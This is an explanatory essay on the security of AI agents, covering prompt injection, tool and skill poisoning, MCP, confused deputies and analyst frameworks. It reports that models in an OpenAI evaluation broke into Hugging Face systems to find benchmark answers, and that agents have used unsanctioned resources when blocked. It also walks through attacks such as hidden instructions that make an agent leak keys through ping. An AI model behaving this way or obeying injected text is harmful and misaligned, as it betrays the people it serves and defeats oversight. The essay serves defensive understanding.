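# The security of AI agents, and why the list of attacks on them is incomplete

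## What an AI agent is made of and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. When software connects it to a mailbox, a web browser or a command line and feeds back the results, it can carry out tasks that it could otherwise only describe. Businesses use agents to write software, sort customer requests and deal with suppliers, and some agents are now used in critical infrastructure and defence. Agent security is the effort to stop outsiders from turning agents against the people they work for. Specialists disagree about how much of this problem is new and whether anyone can draw up a complete list of the attacks.

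The term "AI agent" is loosely defined. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses a working definition of a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. That covers anything from a single assistant to layers of agents handing work to one another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from five countries, six in all, adds that agents work towards goals the user has only partly specified, make long-term plans and run without continuous human intervention.

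### One task, followed through the loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. Unlike Codex, a chatbot would answer with the text of a diagram, which the user could paste in or ignore.

First the harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt starts with general instructions, a definition of every tool the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The user's sentence comes last and is a small part of the prompt. The model cannot open a file itself, so it produces a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents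 to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. Now the model can plan an edit, request it, look at the result and request another. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request. When the user replies, the next prompt includes the earlier messages and tool results.

The README thus ends up in the same prompt as the user's request. If a stranger wrote that file, the model chooses its next action based partly on the stranger's text.

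*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out that many failures of a standalone model end at the generated text unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent's loop has no such natural stopping point. A misleading document can change the agent's plan, and the new plan can lead it to call a tool that alters a record. The agent may later read the altered record as fact.

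### The layers of the stack

The parts of an agent, which engineers call its stack, are the model, the guardrails, the harness, the memory, the tools, and the identities and permissions it runs under. There is no agreed number of layers. The Frontier Model Forum uses four, while *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses seven, including separate layers for cooperation between agents and for governance. For security, it is most useful to know what enters each layer from outside.

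The model interprets the prompt and proposes the next step. Outsiders can attack it through the prompt, or much earlier by tampering with its training data or with a copy of the model that others download. The rest of the agent is built on the assumption that the model is sound.

Guardrails are the checks around the model. Some filter the text going into or out of it, and others limit which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A filter has to process the attacker's text to screen it, so the attacker can target the filter too.

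The harness takes in configuration files, standing instructions and the results of every tool call, and arranges them for the model. The Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it.

Memory holds what the agent keeps beyond a single step. It can be the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, or a permanent one. Its contents come largely from things the agent has read, so a stranger's claim can return weeks later looking like the agent's own note. When an attacker causes this on purpose, it is called memory poisoning.

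Agents act through tools, which also supply the model with text. Each tool has a description of its purpose, and each call returns an output. Either can mislead the model, whether by accident or through deliberate tool poisoning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. According to Chu, tool outputs typically re-enter the prompt with no explicit mark of how far to trust them. Codex does label tool output as such, but the label doesn't indicate whether the model should believe it.

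Agents reach many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) traces a travel request through it. A user asks for a trip; the model turns this into structured requests; a client program translates them into MCP messages; a server matches each message to a tool, such as a flight search; and the results return along the same chain. The protocol has spread quickly, and in July 2026 its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

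MCP specifies how the parts communicate but leaves most of their security to whoever builds them. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." An approved server can often change what it does without new approval. The July 2026 version tightened the rules on authorisation, but these govern who may connect, not whether a connected tool returns trustworthy results. The agent's own protections may not cover such tools either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, a sealed-off area that restricts what commands can touch, applies only to the tool Codex uses to run commands, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

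Skills are another way to extend an agent. In the open format that Agent Skills documents, a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent loads only the name and description of each skill at the start. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts if needed. Anthropic, which devised the format, explains in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) that the names and descriptions go into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The company also warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to leak data, and advises users to install skills only from sources they trust. Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, a malicious skill doesn't need to be disguised as ordinary data, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill.

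The last layer, identities and permissions, determines how much damage an attack on any other layer can do. An agent logs in to other services with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who steals one can act as the agent. Even without theft, a person can misuse an agent that has more permissions than they do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

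Chu argues for guarding each layer separately. If a filter inspects only one kind of material, such as the structured data that tools return, and an attack lies wholly in another, such as a flaw planted in the model during training, the filter receives the same input with or without the attack and is equally likely to raise an alarm either way. This is nearly true by definition, and it holds only for attacks that stay in one layer. Chu recognises that many do not. A poisoned document can pass from a tool into memory and then into a plan, so several filters may each catch part of the attack, but none inspects the whole chain.

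### The email assistant and the stranger's message

The Frontier Model Forum uses an email assistant to illustrate the best-known attack on agents. An unknown sender emails the user a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to collect sensitive mail from the inbox and forward it to the attacker.

The user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail. The harness fetches the unread messages, including the stranger's, and appends them to the prompt. If the model mistakes the hidden lines for a genuine instruction, it requests a search of the inbox. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then requests to send them in an email. The assistant has permission to make each of these calls, and the user may still get a good summary.

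This is prompt injection, which is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The stranger's email is an indirect injection because it arrives in material that the agent reads as part of its work. Web pages, documents and tool outputs can also carry indirect injections. A direct injection comes from the agent's user, such as an employee who types a message meant to make the company's assistant drop its rules. Only someone with user access to the agent can attempt a direct injection, but anyone who knows the address can attempt an indirect one by email.

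The Frontier Model Forum traces the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Chu describes the same fault as a failure to rank instructions by their source. Agents should give priority to the developer, then the business that deploys the agent, then the user, and finally the environment, meaning whatever the agent comes across. Chu says most agents implicitly trust the environment far more than this order warrants. Some developers train their models to respect such a ranking, but the models learn a tendency that can fail on wording the training did not cover.

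Security specialists use a few older terms for the parts of such a case. The *vulnerability* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Here the weakness is that the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, and arguably also that the assistant can write to any address. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines that term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the email assistant, these points include incoming messages, attachments, tool descriptions, stored memories and outgoing mail, which can carry data out. An attack vector is one route across that boundary, here the stranger's email.

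The standard definition of a vector doesn't quite fit agents. The IADC Lexicon's *Attack Vector* entry reproduces the international standards bodies' wording, which describes a route for gaining access to a computer or server in order to do harm there. The stranger in the example never gains access to anything. The agent already has access, and the attacker only needs the agent to read a paragraph. Connecting the assistant to a calendar makes invitations a possible vector too, without anyone discovering a new flaw in the model.

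### The same injection under different permissions

The theft needs an assistant that can read mail from strangers, see sensitive messages and send mail out. If the assistant lacks any one of these abilities, the attack as written fails or achieves less. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a restriction for each. If the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders, the stranger's text never reaches the model, though a message from a colleague's hijacked account still would. If it can see only part of the inbox, the attacker can get only that part. If it can send mail only to approved recipients, the forwarding fails, but the model may still have followed the injected instructions and could write a misleading summary or, if it has permission, delete something.

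An agent's permissions can also make an injection more harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of rights that organisations grant too broadly. If the assistant can also access files and stored passwords, the same injection could lead to changes in systems that have nothing to do with email. It is therefore hard to judge how dangerous an injection is from its wording alone. But restricting an assistant can make it less useful. For example, a sales department has little use for one that ignores messages from strangers.

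A list of approved recipients is a deterministic safeguard, a fixed rule that software outside the model enforces. It blocks the forwarding however the attacker phrases the request, even in ways nobody has thought of yet. But it works only where someone has put it, as the partial reach of the Codex sandbox shows, and it cannot distinguish a wanted message to an approved address from an unwanted one. A probabilistic safeguard is a trained model or classifier that resists or detects attacks most of the time. A classifier that scans incoming mail for suspicious instructions can judge content, which the fixed list cannot, but it will miss some attacks. The Frontier Model Forum considers fixed rules well suited to tools and the agent's environment, and warns that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict. It favours combining the two kinds of safeguard, since fixed rules strict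 enough to work alone may leave the agent too limited to be useful.

### Attacks on agents and attacks by means of agents

In the email case the agent belongs to the victim. Criminals and spies also run their own agents to find weaknesses in other people's systems or write fraudulent messages in bulk, and news reports can easily confuse the two. The Frontier Model Forum limits agent security to agents deployed for a benign purpose, and covers both attacks on them and the accidental harm they do when they misread what a user wants. Chu likewise leaves out human misuse such as automated phishing, but includes research on agents that exploit software flaws by themselves, on the grounds that designers need to know what a hijacked agent could do.

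Both can happen in one incident. An attacker's agent might write the email that hijacks the victim's assistant, which then works for the attacker, using its legitimate access and appearing to operate normally. Better filters on the attacker's model might have prevented the email, but the assistant's owner doesn't control that model. The owner can only change what the assistant reads, what it can access and where it can send things.

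## The analysts' case that agent security is a new field

Companies that have to decide what an agent may read, access and send often take advice from industry analysts, research firms that study the technology market and sell their findings to both buyers and makers of technology. Two of these firms, Gartner and Forrester, hold that agents bring security problems that older methods don't fully cover. Gartner (2026) said this most plainly in April, warning that "new attack vectors and immature security practices" will add to the risks as businesses connect agents to tools through MCP. The firms also suggest that practice will eventually settle on common approaches, but readers mostly have to infer this from the firms' maturity charts, forecasts and comparisons with older technology.

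### What analysts know and how they earn their money

Gartner had revenue of about $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About $5.1 billion of that came from selling research and access to analysts, and most of the rest came from conferences and consulting. Forrester is much smaller, with 2025 revenue of $295.6 million from research, $88.2 million from consulting and $13.1 million from events, according to Daily Research News Online. Forrester has told its investors that a client's contract gives a set number of executives access to research, and that those executives then tell Forrester about their top three to five initiatives.

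Analysts also get much of their evidence from such conversations with clients. Gartner held more than 200,000 of them about AI in 2025. It uses software to analyse what clients search for and ask about, and its analysts write on whatever seems most urgent. Analysts use polls as well, sometimes of small groups, such as the 147 IT leaders who answered a question during a Gartner webinar. Vendors brief analysts on their products, but according to APMdigest's *What to Look for in an Analyst Report*, an analyst speaks with hundreds of a technology's users in a year, which provides a check on what vendors choose to share.

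This is a good way to learn what worries large companies, and analysts probably hear about problems that never become public. But it is poorly suited to measuring how often attacks happen or whether a defence works, because nobody chose the sample for that purpose and only clients can read most of the full reports.

The analysts also have a conflict of interest. Technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of the value of Gartner's contracts in 2024, and Forrester sells to vendors as a secondary market. Gartner's *FAQ* on its vendor rankings says that being a client has no effect on a vendor's inclusion or position. But vendors also use the reports as advertising. Ping Identity's *Your Security Was Built for People, Not Machines* offers Forrester's main report on agent security to prospective customers, and *Market Guide Reprint Tips* recommends Gartner's reports to vendors for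 attracting serious buyers. This doesn't make the analysts wrong, but it means that the public hears the claim of novelty from people who profit from it, so the reasons behind the claim matter more than the firms' authority.

### Why permission no longer implies safe behaviour

Ordinary business software follows steps its programmers wrote, so a security team that knows what the software can access has a fair idea of what it will do. An agent chooses its steps while it runs. Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* describes an agent that tries other ways to reach its goal when it meets an obstacle, such as missing credentials or a dataset it may not open. Some of those ways may involve resources that nobody meant it to use. In one of Forrester's examples, an agent trying to make better use of a company's cloud computers moves work around without asking anyone, which runs up an unexpected bill and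 could disrupt something critical.

Older controls check whether an action is allowed. Forrester argues that an allowed action, such as looking up customer records, can still serve a purpose the company would reject. Its *Introducing AEGIS* contrasts agents with employees, who try a few workarounds and then call the helpdesk or give up. It says agents have infinite willpower. That is an exaggeration, since a harness can cap the number of attempts, but a security team can no longer count on the attempts stopping on their own.

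The second part of the argument is that any text a model reads could carry an attack. "Every token is an attack surface," the Gartner analyst Dennis Xu told a conference in June 2026, according to highlights published by Gartner (2026). (Models divide text into fragments called tokens.) Xu's advice, which follows from the email case, is to treat everything that enters the prompt as a possible instruction and filter all of it. Xu also called indirect injection hard to automate because someone has to plant the malicious page or email by hand, but sending email in bulk is not very difficult.

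Xu's colleague Aaron Lord has proposed a stricter rule. In an announcement for Gartner, he calls any use of an agent a "no-go zone" if the agent can see sensitive data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside in the same workflow. The stranger's email worked because the assistant had all three abilities.

Agents also change faster than security teams can review them. Xu warned that an agent can update itself while running, so that its security drifts from what the company approved, much as an approved MCP server can change. Forrester adds that agents can start other agents, some of them short-lived. It concludes that occasional audits and fixed policies aren't enough, and that most companies don't record enough of an agent's prompts, tool calls and reasoning to work out afterwards why it failed. Forrester gives no figure for this last claim, and the cases in its guide are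 invented scenarios that illustrate possible failures without showing how common they are.

### How far deployment is ahead of practice

The analysts' remaining argument is that companies are adopting agents before they know how to secure them. Survey estimates of adoption vary widely. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports a survey in which only 17% of organisations had deployed agents but more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in the survey. Forrester's last survey of 2025, summarised in the firm's posts on its *Jeff Pollard* page, found that 24% of organisations had agents in production and 50% were piloting them. A 2025 survey by Team8 found that nearly 70% of enterprises had agents in production. Orchid Security, a vendor that cites the Team8 survey in The Hacker News, counts "any system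 that can answer and act" as an agent.

These figures must measure different things. Gartner also says that most deployments are narrow in scope and that fully autonomous agents aren't ready for most business uses. By Gartner's own numbers, then, much of the gap between adoption and security has yet to develop.

Lord, of Gartner, forecast that by 2028, 25% of companies' generative AI applications will suffer at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. Lord also forecast that by 2029, 15% will suffer at least one major incident a year, up from 3%. Lord attributed the increase to MCP's design, which put ease of connection and flexibility first, so mistakes can surface in ordinary use. The announcement doesn't define a minor or major incident, so the forecasts will be hard to check. They also cover all generative AI applications, including those without agents.

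### AEGIS, least agency and intent

Forrester's response is AEGIS (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails For Information Security), a framework for the executives who run a company's security. It has 39 controls, or specific measures, grouped into six domains.

| Domain | What Forrester asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | Policies that software can enforce, and continuous checks | Pause an agent that requests access at odd hours |
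| Identity and access management | A managed identity and a human owner for each agent | Don't give a purchasing agent administrator rights just because its work spans several systems |
| Data security and privacy | Access to data only for a stated purpose | Keep restricted personal data away from an agent that predicts which customers will leave |
| Application security | Scans and reviews of code that agents write | Find the flaw in a change meant to speed up a program |
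| Threat management | Logs of prompts, actions and reasoning steps | Investigate an agent that keeps retrying a refused request |
| Zero Trust architecture | Limits on what agents can access and decide | Isolate an agent that behaves abnormally |

A security officer would have recognised all six domain names before agents existed. Forrester considers the principles that run through them new, above all least agency, which it defines as the minimum decision scope and capability that a task requires, with limits of time, context and role. Zero Trust, an older model that denies access by default, limits what a program can reach, while least agency also limits what an agent may decide once it has access.

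Least privilege gives the email assistant permission to send mail, whereas least agency might let it accept a meeting but require a person's approval before it discusses a price. The principle of least agency is sensible, but someone has to turn it into a rule that software can enforce. Several of Forrester's methods for doing this are narrower permissions: access that expires, authorisation for one purpose, and a gateway that checks each call. It is debatable how much least agency would add if companies wrote more detailed permissions.

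Forrester's own schedule suggests that the principle is hard to put into practice. Under it, a company spends the first three months on governance, the next three on identities and data, and the rest of the first year on securing agents from development to use. It adds least-agency constraints only after twelve months.

"Securing intent" departs further from established practice. Forrester's *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security*, by the analyst Jeff Pollard, defines an agent's intent as a relationship between the objective someone has assigned, the constraints on it, and the path of actions the agent chooses over time. A prompt alone is therefore not enough to determine intent. Pollard separates five layers: what the agent's maker designed it for, why the organisation deployed it, what a person in a given role may ask for, what the user wants, and what the agent sets out to do.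 Problems can arise when any two of these differ. His main example is an OpenAI evaluation in which models trying to get a good benchmark score broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers.

The five layers help to describe such cases. In the patching example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the insider's request to clean up the firewall logs went beyond their role. An ordinary check of the insider's permissions would have caught it too, without any theory of intent. The layers would matter more when every permission is in order but the purpose is still wrong. A security team then has to judge purpose from indirect evidence. Pollard wants teams to examine goals, tool calls, data movements and the agent's written reasoning, but the written reasoning only helps if it reflects what led to the action.

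Products that control access based on intent barely exist. Silverfort's *AI agent intent, explained* (2026) reports that Gartner rates intent-based access control as embryonic, with less than 1% of its potential market. The first obstacle on Gartner's list is confusion over whose intent counts: the agent owner's, the IT department's or the user's. Silverfort sells such a product, so it had little reason to exaggerate the confusion.

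### Guardian agents and what a Market Guide implies

Gartner puts more weight on using AI to supervise AI. It defines a guardian agent as a system that supervises other agents and helps keep their actions within set goals and boundaries. Gartner (2025) described three roles for guardian agents. Reviewers check what an AI system has produced, monitors track actions so that a person or another system can follow up, and protectors change or block actions and permissions while an agent is running. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan said guardian agents are needed because groups of agents communicate too fast for people to keep up with their errors and malicious activity.

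In February 2026 Gartner issued its first Market Guide for these products. Unlike Gartner's better-known Magic Quadrant, which compares vendors on a chart, a Market Guide defines a market, sets out what clients can expect in the short term and describes some representative vendors without rating them. Gartner says it uses the format when products and buyers' requirements are still changing, which makes comparing vendors less useful. It also uses Market Guides for old markets whose products have become interchangeable, but this guide's contents show that the market is young. In passages that Orchid Security quotes, Gartner calls current deployments mainly prototypes or pilots, and Orchid reports that agent platforms still lack standard interfaces for the supervisors to use. Vendors also disagree about where in a company's systems the supervisor should sit.

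Gartner's forecasts for guardian agents are bold, though it seems to have cut one of them. In June 2025 it expected them to make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. The February 2026 figure was at least 6%, or more than $3 billion a year, according to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a set of unsigned notes on the report. AgilePoint, a vendor that gives the Guide away, advertises the same $3 billion, but the notes are a weak source for the percentage. If they are right, Gartner roughly halved its estimate in eight months, though it may have measured the market differently the second time. According to IT Brew, Gartner also expects guardian agents to rise from less than 1% of companies' spending on agentic AI to between 5% and 7% by 2028, and by 2029 to let more than 70% of companies do without about half of the older systems protecting agents' activities.

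Like any filter, a guardian that is itself a model adds to the attack surface. The Guide accepts that guardians could introduce errors and vulnerabilities of their own, and it calls for independent monitoring of them and logs that nobody can alter.

In a passage of the Guide quoted by the vendor Polygraf AI, Gartner expects that through 2028 at least 80% of agents' unauthorised transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing or misguided AI behaviour, and no more than a fifth from malicious attacks. This prediction fits poorly with the emphasis on new attacks, and Gartner's case for guardian agents evidently doesn't depend on a growing list of attack vectors. Attacks still matter, because one theft can cost more than many small lapses.

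The label has spread anyway. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) used it in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* to describe new Microsoft tools that treat agents as insider threats.

### The breach Forrester predicted for 2026

Most of these forecasts run to 2028 or later, but one from Forrester can already be checked. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* said that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach that year and lead to employee dismissals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) attributes the prediction to the analyst Paddy Harrington and interprets it to mean that companies' own agents would breach data, accidentally or deliberately. Harrington thought the dismissals would be unfair because such breaches result from a cascade of failures rather than one employee's actions.

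The prediction will come true only if a deployed agent is involved in a breach, the public learns of it, and people lose their jobs over it. Three cases from 2026 nearly meet these conditions.

At Meta, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the engineer followed the agent's flawed advice, and sensitive user data became accessible to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The agent was in real use, and the press reported the incident. But the data is only known to have been exposed to Meta's own staff, so it is a stretch to call this a public breach, and the agent only gave advice that a person then acted on.

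The dismissal happened in a different incident, described in the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor. A developer deployed AI-generated code that brought down a production system, and the company fired the developer even though it had strongly encouraged the use of AI coding tools. This closely fits Harrington's worry about scapegoats, but the incident was an outage with no reported data breach.

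The Hugging Face incident was clearly a breach, and agentic models caused it. But the models were being evaluated at the time, and Forrester itself concluded from the incident that agentic AI can create business risk "long before deployment". By that description, the evaluation can't count as a deployment.

None of these cases meets all the terms of the prediction, so strictly speaking it had not come true by early December 2026. On a looser reading, only the part about the breach had come true, not the part about dismissals. Employers seldom announce why they fire people, so a qualifying case may exist that nobody outside the company knows about. Even if the prediction had clearly come true, it would have been little evidence of new attack vectors, because Harrington's reasoning was that agents without proper guardrails may sacrifice accuracy for speed, which can happen without an attacker.

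### The grounds for expecting convergence

The closest thing to a date for convergence comes from Gartner's Hype Cycle, which charts how a technology moves from early excitement to routine use. Gartner places agentic AI as a whole at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" and says that many mechanisms for managing its risks are still maturing. Heng (2026), in *Gartner Just Published the Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Security*, reports that Gartner expects agentic AI security to reach the plateau at the end of the chart in two to five years. Heng works for Straiker, a vendor that Gartner names in the same profile. Software Strategies Blog reports that AI cybersecurity governance is further off, at five to ten years from mainstream adoption.

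Even if every large company bought agent security products, those products could work in incompatible ways. Some forecasts, though, predict particular shared practices. Enterprise Security Tech's *Inside IDC's 2026 Security FutureScape* reports that IDC, another analyst firm, expects that by 2027, 60% of organisations deploying agents will require an AI bill of materials, a standard inventory of the models, datasets and other components in a system. Consolidation among vendors may also lead to shared practices. Litan told IT Brew that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Check Point, all established security companies, are buying firms that are moving into guardian agents.

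The other argument is historical. *Cybersecurity and Agentic AI*, by the venture investor Inovia, says that each new platform brings new vulnerabilities and then an industry grows up to deal with them, as happened with firewalls and antivirus software for networks and servers. The analyst firm Forrester has its own precedent in Zero Trust, a model it named in 2009 and now calls the gold standard. Forrester reports that 74% of security decision-makers say their senior leaders have committed to adopting Zero Trust. AEGIS extends that model.

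Zero Trust shows that security teams can come to share an approach, but also how long that can take. Seventeen years after Forrester coined the term, about a quarter of those decision-makers still could not report a commitment to adopt it, and those who could may not have adopted it yet. Zero Trust also concerns access, which fixed rules can settle. Nothing in its history indicates that companies will find an equally firm rule for intent.

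Both firms expect much of the eventual practice to come from methods and products companies already have. In June 2026, the Gartner analyst John Watts urged security teams to map the new attack surfaces that agents create. In the same announcement, Gartner (2026) noted that securing an AI application doesn't always mean starting from scratch. Pollard went further in August, writing for Forrester that many of the necessary capabilities already exist in companies' current security tools, and that new products would fill the gaps left by autonomous agents, their tool calls and the permissions people delegate to them. Pollard was introducing a guide that matches the controls in AEGIS to 23 areas of technology.

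## The case that these are familiar security problems

If companies can secure agents largely with tools they already own, the problems may be old too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lean towards this view. They tell organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a "separate or standalone discipline", because an AI system is still software that runs on hardware and exchanges data over networks. In the trade press, *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (Hale, 2026) advises readers to reframe what they already know. People who hold this view accept that agents are dangerous, but they think most of the danger comes from mistakes that security engineers described decades ago, and that the old remedies still work where someone applies them.

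### The compiler and the billing file

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) took the idea from an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how customers used the programming language, and Tymshare let it write to any file in a system directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite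 the billing records.

Every check had worked as designed. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use for each.

The obvious repairs don't work well. A programmer could make the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. Blocking the whole directory would stop people who had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to select one of two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer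 would supply another for the debugging output. A customer could no longer make the compiler overwrite the billing file just by giving its name.

### The same confusion in an agent

The email assistant that forwards private mail to a stranger fits Hardy's pattern closely.

| Step | Tymshare's compiler | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The owner grants authority for a real task | Permission to write in the system directory | Permission to read the inbox and send mail |
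| An outsider supplies input of a kind the program normally accepts | A file name | A message |
| The program applies its own authority to that input | It asks to open the billing file | It asks to search the inbox and send the results |
| The check examines the wrong party's rights | The compiler may write there, though the customer may not | The assistant may send mail, though the stranger may not read it |
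| The outsider gets something they could not have done directly | The billing records are gone | The private mail is out |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

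One weakness in the comparison is that a model has no equivalent of the lines of code where Hardy's compiler opened files, which a programmer could find and rewrite. Any text in the prompt can affect any request the model makes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls for treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record reports that the usual ways of fixing a confused deputy don't apply to language models.

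Hardy's solution still has some use outside the model. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents. For a morning summary, the harness could give the assistant a ticket to read unread messages but none to send anything, so it could not forward the mail. The problem returns when a task needs both tickets. Hardy could rely on the compiler's code to use the right ticket each time, but in an agent the model makes that choice.

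### Least privilege and borrowed programs

The principle of least privilege is older than Hardy's paper. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. A calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, which is one of the six agencies' examples, breaks this rule just as an over-privileged program would have in 1975.

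Some parallels are quite exact. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, and were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of its components can then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

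Saltzer and Schroeder explain why a list of attacks is never complete. Security aims to prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove success "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated." They were writing about shared computers, so an incomplete list isn't in itself evidence that agents have created a new kind of problem.

They also discussed confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data without letting it pass the data on. A skill from a public marketplace is much like a borrowed program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole agent. It treats the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the operating system's core, tools as the core's services, and skills as the programs a user installs.

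Pirch and colleagues then examined four open-source agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared prompt, so the output of one tool can influence the next, whereas operating systems have long kept running programs out of each other's memory. The agents also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An operating system would put the check out of that code's reach. NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent inside a sandbox, had the most complete protection against unwanted network connections. So the known techniques were available, but most of these agents used them only partly or not at all.

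Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques can mitigate many of the weaknesses but that some capabilities are insecure by design. Skills are only partly comparable to ordinary programs. A program contains the steps it will carry out, whereas a skill gives written instructions and leaves the model to choose the tools at run time. Because the same skill can lead to different actions in different contexts, reading it before installation is less informative than reading a program's code. The team also deliberately studied a very exposed kind of agent and excluded coding assistants with tighter controls, so its results may not hold for agents in general.

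### Eleven real attacks and five old principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by a team that includes Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha, compares eleven real attacks with five established security principles. All eleven broke the rule that sensitive information must not flow to untrusted places. At least six also violated the principle of least privilege, and three got past a check that should have covered every request.

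One of the attacks targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address that ping looked up, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker. The hidden instructions exploited the model, but the theft also depended on an ordinary flaw in the list of approved commands.

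All eleven attacks broke the rule against leaking information, but that rule covers almost any data theft, and attacks are easy to match with broad principles after the event. It is also the hardest of the five principles to apply to an agent, because nobody yet knows how to enforce it precisely inside a model. The usual method is to label data by its source and track the labels as a program uses the data. A model mixes everything in its prompt, so the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries every label from the input. Soon all the data carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

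*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that traditional principles can stop many attacks on agents, but that some classes of attack pose new problems. Provable defences rest on a stated assumption. Some cryptographic proofs, for example, assume that factoring large numbers is difficult. It is unclear what the corresponding assumption would be for an agent.

### The Unit 42 comparison

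Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran an experiment to find the source of agents' weaknesses. In work published by May 2025, it built the same investment assistant twice, once on CrewAI and once on AutoGen, two open-source frameworks for building agents. Both versions used the same instructions, models and tools, and each had one agent to deal with the customer, one to gather news and one to manage shares.

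Unit 42 ran nine attack scenarios on two versions of an AI assistant, each built with a different framework. Three made the assistant reveal its member agents, their instructions or the details of their tools. The others reached a private network, stole credential files, obtained a cloud access token, extracted a database table, read another customer's transactions, and used a malicious web page to leak a conversation. Unit 42 found that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools rather than from the frameworks.

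The theft of another customer's transactions is the clearest example of an old fault. The attacker asked for a transaction by its number, and the tool returned it without checking whose it was. A website that lacked the same check would have the same problem, and Unit 42 recommends scanning the tool for vulnerabilities. In four more scenarios, it recommends sandboxing the code or cleaning the tool's input, along with firmer prompts and content filters. For the remaining four, the three disclosures and the malicious web page, it lists only prompts and filters. Unit 42 therefore recommends a specific fix from established software security in five of the nine scenarios.

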